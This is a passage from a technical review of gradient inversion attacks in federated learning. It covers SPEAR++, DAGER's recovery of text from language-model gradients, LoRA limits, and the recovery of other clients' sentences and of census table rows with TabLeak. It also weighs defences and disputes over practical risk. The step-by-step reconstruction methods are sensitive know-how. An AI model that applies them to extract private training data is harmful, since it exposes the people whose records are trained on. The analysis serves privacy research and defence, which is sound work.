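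Most picks fail, so a batch of 16 images takes about 180,000 of them. The number roughly doubles with each further image, which limits the attack to batches of about 25. The attack recovered 99 of 100 batches of 20 ImageNet images up to rounding error, in under three minutes per batch. It needs a fully connected layer followed by ReLU, so in convolutional networks it recovers only processed features.

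*SPEAR++* (Dimitrov et al., 2025) removed most of the guesswork by using gradient descent to look for combinations with as many zeros as possible. On a network 4,000 neurons wide, it recovered every batch of 150 small CIFAR-10 images and 77% of batches of 210. The width of the layer still matters, since at a width of 1,000 SPEAR++ recovered only 41% of batches of 100. With noise about a tenth the size of a typical gradient entry, it still produced good, though no longer exact, images from 88% of batches of 150.

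### How DAGER tests each word

Text needs no such unmixing because the vocabulary is finite. An attacker who knows the space can test whether each word's embedding lies in it. *DAGER* (2024) uses this idea, and so benefits from the discreteness that made gradient matching hard.

Suppose that embeddings have three numbers instead of GPT-2's 768, and that the client's text is "nice weather". The embedding of "nice" is (0, 1, 1) and that of "weather" is (1, 0, 2). The server doesn't see these, but it receives mixtures of them in the gradient, such as (2, 1, 5), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, 3). All three lie in one plane, where the third number equals twice the first plus the second. The server checks each word in the vocabulary against this plane. "Nice" and "weather" both lie in it, since 1 = 2×0 + 1 and 2 = 2×1 + 0. "Rain", at (1, 1, 1), does not, because its third number would have to be 3. It is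 about 0.82 from the plane, so the server rules it out.

In a real model, the attack takes the gradient of one matrix in the first attention layer, computes the space it spans, and measures each word's distance from that space. Rounding errors keep the distance from being exactly zero, so the attack accepts words whose distance is below a small threshold. For a batch of 32 sentences with 391 tokens in total, this test cut GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 to fewer than 300 possible first words.

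The attack then uses the second attention layer to recover the word order. In models that generate text from left to right, such as GPT-2 and Llama, the vector that enters this layer at a given position depends only on the words up to that position. The attack can therefore compute the vector for any beginning of a sentence and test whether it lies in the space spanned by the second layer's gradient. It first tests single words, which in the example above left exactly the 32 correct candidates. It then extends each remaining beginning by every recovered word, keeps the extensions that pass, and repeats until none do. The attack needs no labels and no language model as a prior.

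Text is harder to recover from BERT's gradients because each vector depends on the whole sentence, including later words. The attack therefore has to test complete sentences, and the number of combinations grows quickly. On Rotten Tomatoes, its ROUGE-1 score for BERT fell from 100 for single reviews to 37.1 for batches of eight.

### Where DAGER stops working

The test also fails if the client's text has too many tokens. In the three-dimensional example, a third word that did not lie in the plane would make the mixtures fill all of space, and every word in the vocabulary would pass. In general, the total number of tokens in the batch has to stay below the model's width, which is the length of its embeddings. The ROUGE-1 scores in *DAGER* show how abrupt this limit can be:

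| Model (width), dataset | Batch of 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (768), CoLA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 30.3 |
| GPT-2 (768), Rotten Tomatoes | 100 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 7B (4,096), CoLA | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| Llama 2 7B (4,096), Rotten Tomatoes | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

On CoLA, DAGER's word-pair score on Llama 2 was also above 99 at a batch size of 128. Larger models leak more because DAGER can handle more tokens when the model is wider. LAMP scored 73.3 for single words on GPT-2 with one CoLA sentence and 8.9 with eight. Training locally for ten passes over 16 reviews before sending an update lowered DAGER's score on GPT-2 only to 95.4.

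According to the paper, the requirement that a batch's total token count be below the model's width is "almost always satisfied" in practice. This is true of the short sentences in most of its tests, but a batch of 16 documents of 512 tokens each contains 8,192 tokens, twice the width of Llama 2 7B. The paper's only test on long documents used a batch size of 1.

In *SOMP*, Li and Li (2026) tested DAGER on GPT-J, which has the same width as Llama 2 7B, using batches of long movie reviews, each cut off at 512 tokens. DAGER's ROUGE-L score was 58.4 for four reviews, 39.2 for eight and 31.6 for sixteen. Four reviews have at most 2,048 tokens, well below the model's width, so the width limit cannot explain the score of 58.4. Part of the shortfall may come from Li and Li's own version of DAGER, which scored only 92.9 for four CoLA sentences, whereas the original had perfect word scores on GPT-2.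 Length alone does not explain the shortfall, because DAGER remained highly effective on single long reviews.

Li and Li's attack scored 89.3, 73.5 and 76.4 on the same reviews. It generates many candidate sentences, computes each one's gradient, and looks for a small set of sentences whose gradients add up to the gradient the client sent. This last step contributed the most to its results and works on whole sentences, so it can still choose between candidates when the test for individual words is unreliable.

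### Low-rank fine-tuning

Many clients would not train all of a large model's parameters. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they freeze the original weights and train two narrow matrices whose product is added to those weights. The matrices' shared dimension $r$ is called the rank, and the gradient's rank cannot exceed it. DAGER's limit is then the LoRA rank instead of the model's width.

*DAGER* reports ROUGE scores of 94 to 95 at a LoRA rank of 256. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) object in *MineGrad* that typical ranks are between 1 and 64, and that the attack works only if the whole batch has no more tokens than the rank. A rank of 16 allows about one sentence. Ordinary LoRA settings therefore block this particular attack, although nobody chose them for privacy and they give no guarantee.

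Meerza and colleagues try to get around the limit by returning to gradient matching. Their attack penalizes embeddings that lie outside the space spanned by the gradient, then orders the words by comparing the gradient of each partial sentence with the full one. They report better reconstructions than earlier attacks under LoRA-style training. Their theory is less convincing, because it assumes the gradient's space contains all the client's embeddings. A space of 16 dimensions cannot contain 200 independent embeddings, so when the number of tokens exceeds the rank, the penalty is at best a useful heuristic.

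### Reading other clients' texts

Each of these attackers sees a single client's update. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) showed in November that a client can recover other clients' text from the average of all clients' updates. Each client receives the model before and after a round. The attacker divides the difference by the learning rate to get the average gradient, then subtracts its own contribution. A server behind secure aggregation would see much the same information.

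The attack first lists the words that the other clients used. In models with separate input and output embeddings, the nonzero rows of the input-embedding gradient identify these words directly, a leak that McMahan and colleagues mentioned in their 2016 footnote. The attack then builds candidate sentences from the list, guided by the output layer's gradient and the model's estimate of how fluent the text is. To check a candidate, it computes the sentence's gradient and tests whether that gradient is present in the average at the same strength for several of the sentence's words. Finally, it subtracts the gradients of all confirmed sentences and repeats the process on the remainder.

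In one test, four clients each trained the small language model Pythia-160M on 32 short movie-review texts. These contained 2,048 tokens in total, well above the model's width of 768. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly, and repeated subtraction raised this to 100, with no false recoveries. The paper's headline figure is 80.2%, for averages with up to four times as many tokens as the model's width. Some smaller tests above the width went better. In one, the attack recovered all 32 emails, which were cut off at 48 tokens. The attack can pass DAGER's limit because it relies on a wider layer inside the model and its limit there depends on the number of different tokens, not on how often they occur.

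DAGER recovered no sentence exactly in any of these tests, even below its limit, but requiring an exact match is harsh. A model learning to predict the next word never takes the last word of a sentence as input, so DAGER cannot recover that word, and its output always lacks at least one word of the original.

Shrikanth and colleagues describe the protocol as FedAvg, but in their main setup each client sends the gradient of one batch, which is FedSGD with many clients. They also varied the number of local steps and the learning rate over 20 settings, and recovery did not change. With 512 short sentences in the average, however, the attack recovered only 41 to 43% of them. On emails cut off at 96 tokens, a third of the sentences it accepted were wrong. The full attack works only on models built like Pythia and GPT-J, which run two parts of each layer in parallel. On GPT-2, a reduced version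 recovered at most 10 sentences in any test. The attack also assumes that clients train the whole model. LoRA freezes the embedding layer, so the list of words would not be available.

Clipping the gradients made no difference, but every level of Gaussian noise that Shrikanth and colleagues tried reduced exact recovery to zero. This does not show how much noise is enough, because the attack accepts a sentence only if its gradient fits within fixed error limits. An attacker who expected noise could loosen those limits, though this would produce more false matches. LAMP, which looks for the best match instead of an exact one, still recovered most of the words in single sentences from noisy gradients.

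## Recovering table rows: TabLeak and the dispute over practical risk

Banks and hospitals keep much of their most sensitive data in tables, which pose two problems for an attacker. First, a row mixes categories, such as occupation, with numbers, such as age, and gradient matching can adjust a number gradually but not a category. Second, a wrong row looks as plausible as a right one. A badly reconstructed photo is visibly noisy, but "female, 43, divorced, works in sales" may or may not describe a real customer. *TabLeak* (Vero, Balunović and colleagues, 2023), the lab's attack on tables, addresses both problems when the attacker is an honest-but-curious server.

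### How TabLeak works

A neural network receives a category as a list of zeros with a single 1. If marital status can be married, single or divorced, then "single" becomes (0, 1, 0). The attack's main test data is the Adult dataset of US census records. Each record describes a person with eight categories and six numbers, which become 105 numbers after this encoding.

TabLeak gives every option a score $z_j$ that can take any value, and converts the scores with the softmax function:

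$$\sigma(z)_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The results are positive and add up to 1. For example, scores of (1, 2, 0) become about (0.24, 0.67, 0.09). The attack computes a dummy gradient from these softened categories, compares it with the client's gradient by cosine similarity, and adjusts the scores over 1,500 steps. It then picks the option with the largest value, here "single".

One search often ends at a poor answer, so TabLeak runs 30 searches from different random starting points and combines the results. The order of rows in a batch does not affect the gradient, so the first row of one reconstruction may be the third row of another. To align them, the attack takes the reconstruction with the best-matching gradient as its reference and reorders the rows of the others to agree with it in as many fields as possible. Then it takes the median of each field. If three searches give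 a person's age as 41, 43 and 80, the median is 43, so the bad search has little effect.

### Which fields to trust

The 30 searches also help with the second problem, because fields on which they agree tend to be correct. For a category with $|D|$ options, let $p_m$ be the share of searches that chose option $m$. TabLeak measures disagreement by the normalized entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log |D|} \sum_m p_m \log p_m$$

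This is 0 if all searches agree and 1 if they are spread evenly over the options. For a yes/no field on which ten searches split 9 to 1,

$$H = -(0.9 \log_2 0.9 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1) \approx 0.47$$

A 5-to-5 split gives an entropy of 1, so the attacker should trust the first field more. For numerical fields, TabLeak assumes the errors are Gaussian and computes the entropy from the variance across searches.

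The attacker can calculate these scores without knowing the true data, but agreement between searches doesn't prove that a value is correct, since they may all settle on the same wrong one. In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) criticize the score as a heuristic that requires running a computationally demanding attack many times.

### Results on census records

Vero and colleagues attacked an untrained network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. They counted a category as correct if it matched exactly, and a number if it was within about a third of the column's standard deviation. For age, this allows an error of 4.2 years. The table shows the percentage of correct fields when the attacker knows the labels:

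| Batch size | TabLeak | Geiping and colleagues' attack | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95.2 | 91.1 | 53.9 |
| 16 | 89.9 | 75.0 | 55.1 |
| 32 | 79.3 | 66.6 | 58.0 |
| 64 | 73.4 | 62.5 | 59.0 |
| 128 | 71.4 | 59.5 | 61.2 |

If the attacker has to work out the labels from the gradient, TabLeak's score falls to 76.9% at a batch size of 32 and stays at 71.4% at 128. Both parts of the method contribute. At a batch size of 32, the score is 74.3% without combining the searches and 70.8% without the softmax step.

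Random guessing here means drawing each field from the column's true distribution, which a real attacker would not usually know. An attacker who did know it could guess more accurately by always choosing the most common category. If 90% of people share a category, that method is right 90% of the time, while random draws are right 82% of the time. TabLeak's lead of 10 percentage points at a batch size of 128 might shrink against this better method.

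The entropy score makes these reconstructions more useful to an attacker. In the most trusted quarter of fields at a batch size of 128, 94.3% of categorical values and 93.5% of numerical values were correct, compared with 62.8% and 42.2% in the least trusted quarter. Nearly everyone may have the same value in some of the trusted fields, so a fair test would compare the reconstructions with guesses for the same fields. Overall, accuracy was up to 30 percentage points higher for categorical values than for numerical ones. Vero and colleagues find this worrying because sensitive fields, such as the result of a test for a sexually transmitted infection, are often categorical.

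### Clients that train for several steps

Under FedAvg, the server sees only the parameters before and after local training. Suppose a model has a single parameter $w$, and the gradient for an example $x$ is $w - x$. A client with the examples 4 and 8 starts at $w = 0$ and takes one step for each, with a learning rate of 0.5. The first step moves $w$ to 2 and the second moves it to 5. If the server treats this change as the sum of two gradients at the starting point, it divides 5 by 0.5 and gets 10 as the sum of the examples, instead of 12. If it simulates both steps, 4 followed by 8 leads exactly to 5.

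Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues (2022) used this kind of simulation for the attack in *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging*. It runs the client's entire local training on dummy data and adjusts the data until the simulated update matches the real one. An attacker at the server does not know which examples the client put in which batch, so the attack fixes a random split and keeps a separate copy of every example for each pass over the data. The client uses the same examples in every pass, though their order may differ, so the attack penalizes differences between passes in an order-independent quantity, such as the average of all the images. It estimates how many examples belong to each class by interpolating between the model's behavior before and after local training. Finally, it pairs up the copies and averages them.

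In one test, each client trained on 50 images of handwritten characters for ten passes in batches of five, or 100 steps. The attack recovered 65.5% of the images when given the number in each class, compared with 8.3% for an attack that treats the update as a single gradient. It still recovered more than 45% when it had to estimate the class counts.

More passes over the same data often made the attack easier. On CIFAR-100's small color photos, it recovered 9.1% of the images after one pass and 58.8% after ten, probably because each image influenced the update repeatedly. When the ten passes used one image per batch, for a total of 500 steps, it recovered 12.2%. These tests used untrained networks, and the attacker knew the number of passes and the batch size.

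TabLeak applies the same simulation to tables. When a client with 32 rows from the Adult dataset made one pass in four batches, the attack recovered 79.7% of fields. After ten passes, or 40 steps, it recovered 73.7%, while random guessing scored 57.7% and the older attack 56.6%. Local training gave little protection, but 32 rows is a very small dataset for a bank or a hospital. A client with thousands of rows would take many more steps, and the attacker would have many more rows to separate.

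### What reduced the leakage

As with images, leakage was worst early in training. TabLeak's score at a batch size of 32 fell from 79.1% in the first epoch to 64.5% in the fifteenth.

The choice of model made a larger difference. TabLeak recovered 89.6% of fields against a network with three layers of 400 neurons, but only 44.5% against a linear model, fewer than random guessing. A likely reason is that a linear model sorting Adult rows into two classes has only about 106 independent gradient entries, one per input number plus a bias, which cannot determine the 3,360 numbers in a batch of 32 rows. With a batch of one row, an attacker could still recover the row exactly by dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient. The linear model's best accuracy was almost the same as the two-layer network's on Adult (84.7% versus 84.8%) but clearly lower on a German credit dataset (73.0% versus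 80.9%).

Gaussian noise also worked well on Adult at a batch size of 32:

| Standard deviation of noise | Fields recovered by TabLeak | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3% | 84.6% |
| 0.001 | 75.4% | 84.5% |
| 0.01 | 58.0% | 84.4% |
| 0.1 | 41.3% | 84.1% |

Noise of 0.01 made the attack no better than random guessing and lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Smaller batches needed more noise.

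This noise gives no formal privacy guarantee because the clients did not clip their gradients. Differential privacy requires noise proportional to the most that any one person can change the update, and without clipping that change has no limit. For example, noise of 0.01 hides a typical row well if it changes the gradient by 0.001, but an unusual row might change it by 1 and still be exposed.

### The 65 million estimate

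Vero and colleagues assume that about 260 million US adults have accounts at banks that take part in federated learning. Their attack can recover a quarter of the fields in a large batch with high confidence, so they estimate that a breach would affect at least 65 million people, which would make it the sixth-largest financial data breach in history.

This treats a quarter of the fields as if they were a quarter of the people. A batch of 128 Adult rows has 1,792 fields, so the trusted quarter contains 448, or 3.5 per person. TabLeak ranks the fields of all rows together, so the 448 could be the complete records of 32 people, or three or four fields from each of the 128. If they were spread evenly, all 260 million people would be affected, but each would have only a few fields exposed. About 27 of the 448 would also be wrong, and the attacker would not know which.

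The estimate also assumes that every bank's system is as vulnerable as the untrained network in the experiment, and that the server attacks every customer's data. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that a server can pick out about a quarter of the fields in a batch of 128 and reconstruct roughly 94% of those correctly.

### The dispute over realistic settings

Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review with its own experiments, conclude that gradient leakage is a limited threat to practical systems. Later papers report much stronger attacks. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, set out to recover images under realistic conditions, while Diana and colleagues and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recover examples exactly. They make different assumptions, so a success in one setting does not refute a failure in another:

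| Paper | Server | Protocol | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Honest-but-curious | FedSGD and FedAvg | Mostly convolutional | Images |
| Fan and colleagues | Honest-but-curious | 1 to 12 local steps | Mostly a small pretrained ResNet | Images |
| Diana and colleagues | Malicious | Mainly FedSGD on all of a client's data, over several rounds | Three-layer, fully connected | Mostly tables |
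| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (passive tests) | Honest-but-curious | One round of FedSGD | Two-layer, fully connected, untrained | Images and a sensor table |

Du and colleagues first argue that local training defeats the attacks. They measured image quality by LPIPS, a perceptual distance on which lower is better, and regarded anything above 0.1 as unrecognizable. With four CIFAR-10 images, the distance rose from 0.019 after one local step to 0.150 after four. Their proof that the error grows with each step assumes that the attacker treats the update as a single gradient, a weakness that simulating the client's training corrects. They also tested attackers who knew the batch size and could run this simulation, and reconstruction still failed as the number of batches grew to ten. However, these clients made only one pass over their data. Dimitrov and colleagues' attack also did badly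 on CIFAR-100 after one pass and succeeded only after several, so the two sets of results are compatible.

The second argument is that large inputs are hard to reconstruct. In Du and colleagues' tests, the attacks worked well on images smaller than 64×64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30, and worked poorly beyond that. They also prove that if a batch contains more numbers than the model has parameters, at least one different batch has the same gradient. Tables are much smaller than photos. A batch of 128 Adult rows contains 13,440 numbers, while the network that TabLeak attacked has roughly 21,000 parameters, so the theorem doesn't apply. Du and colleagues ran no experiments on tables, and their reassurance about large inputs doesn't extend to such small ones.

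They also found that attacks worked only early in training. On VGG-11, one of their nine networks, reconstructions stayed below 10 decibels after about 15 of 100 rounds. Fan and colleagues blame the search method instead, arguing that the gradient contains enough information but older attacks stop before they find a good match. Their attack matches only the largest half of the gradient's entries and shortens steps that would overshoot. They tested it on pretrained models at intervals up to round 10,000.

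On microscope images of lung and colon tissue, in batches of 16, their attack averaged 18.4 decibels when clients took one local step and 13.6 when they took twelve. Geiping and colleagues' attack scored below 9 in both cases. Three volunteers judged 20.4% of the images reconstructed after twelve steps to be recognizable. Local training therefore reduces leakage, as Du and colleagues say, but one recognizable medical image in five is still a serious leak. A recognizable image can also lack the private detail. In Du and colleagues' tests, reconstructed clocks had the right outline but did not show the time.

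The two papers also disagree about simple defenses. Du and colleagues report that rounding each gradient entry to two bits stopped three attacks and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 by at most 5%. Fan and colleagues found that rounding stopped their attack only when it also reduced the model's accuracy to about 10%, at least for clients that took one local step. They used different images and tested one bit and four bits but not two, so they did not test Du and colleagues' best case. Secure aggregation worked better. The attack failed once the server saw only the sum of three clients' updates, covering 576 images. But the cryptography took each client about 700 seconds per round, compared with 2.6 seconds for training.

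Du and colleagues wrote that an honest-but-curious server using formulas could recover only a single image from a shallow model. *SPEAR* had already recovered whole batches, and the attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi goes further by subtracting each recovered example's share of the gradients, which may isolate another example. In the earlier example of two inputs that activate the same neuron, the weight gradients added up to (0.20, 0.28) and the bias gradients to 0.4. Suppose another neuron responds only to the first input, (0.4, 0.9), and so reveals it. The server can then compute that input's share of the first neuron's gradients, (0.12, 0.27) and 0.3, and subtract it. This leaves (0.08, 0.01) and 0.1, and dividing the first by the second gives the second input, (0.8, 0.1).

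The attack subtracts a candidate only after checking that some label would produce exactly the observed bias gradients. The attacker therefore knows which examples are real, which TabLeak's entropy score cannot guarantee. Unusual examples tend to be recovered first because they activate neurons that few others do.

The attack recovered nearly all ImageNet images in batches of up to 128, but only 17.5% in batches of 256. On MNIST digits, it recovered 1.7% in batches of 128. On a table of smartphone motion measurements, it recovered every row in batches of 64 and 47.5% of rows in batches of 128. The attack requires a model with a fully connected first layer, which is unusual in models for photos but common in models for tables. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave FedAvg to future work, so they do not answer Du and colleagues' argument about local training.

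Diana and colleagues recovered all 2,048 rows of a client's census income data in 11 rounds, but their server alters the model. It gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but its own threshold. If the weights picked out only age, one neuron might respond to everyone over 40 and the next to everyone over 45. After rescaling, the difference between their gradients would come only from people aged 40 to 45. The server keeps narrowing these ranges until each contains one person, then recovers that person's row by division.

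To check that a slice contains only one person's row, the server changes the last layer's weights every round, which changes how much each row contributes to the gradient. It then tests whether the gradient of a slice from the previous round is a combination of the gradients of the smaller slices inside it. This is always true if each smaller slice contains at most one row. If two rows share a smaller slice, their proportions will have changed and the test will almost certainly fail, provided the rows are linearly independent. In the experiment on income data, the attack produced no false rows.

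The client has to accept the altered model and use the same data in every round. *Hear No Evil* (2025) argues that clients can detect malicious servers with statistical checks on the parameters before training, so malicious attacks are not a serious threat to practical systems. Diana and colleagues say that the server can make the later layers look realistic, but the first layer in their experiment has 1,000 neurons with identical weights. A client that compared two of these neurons would notice, but in their threat model clients trust the server and do not check.
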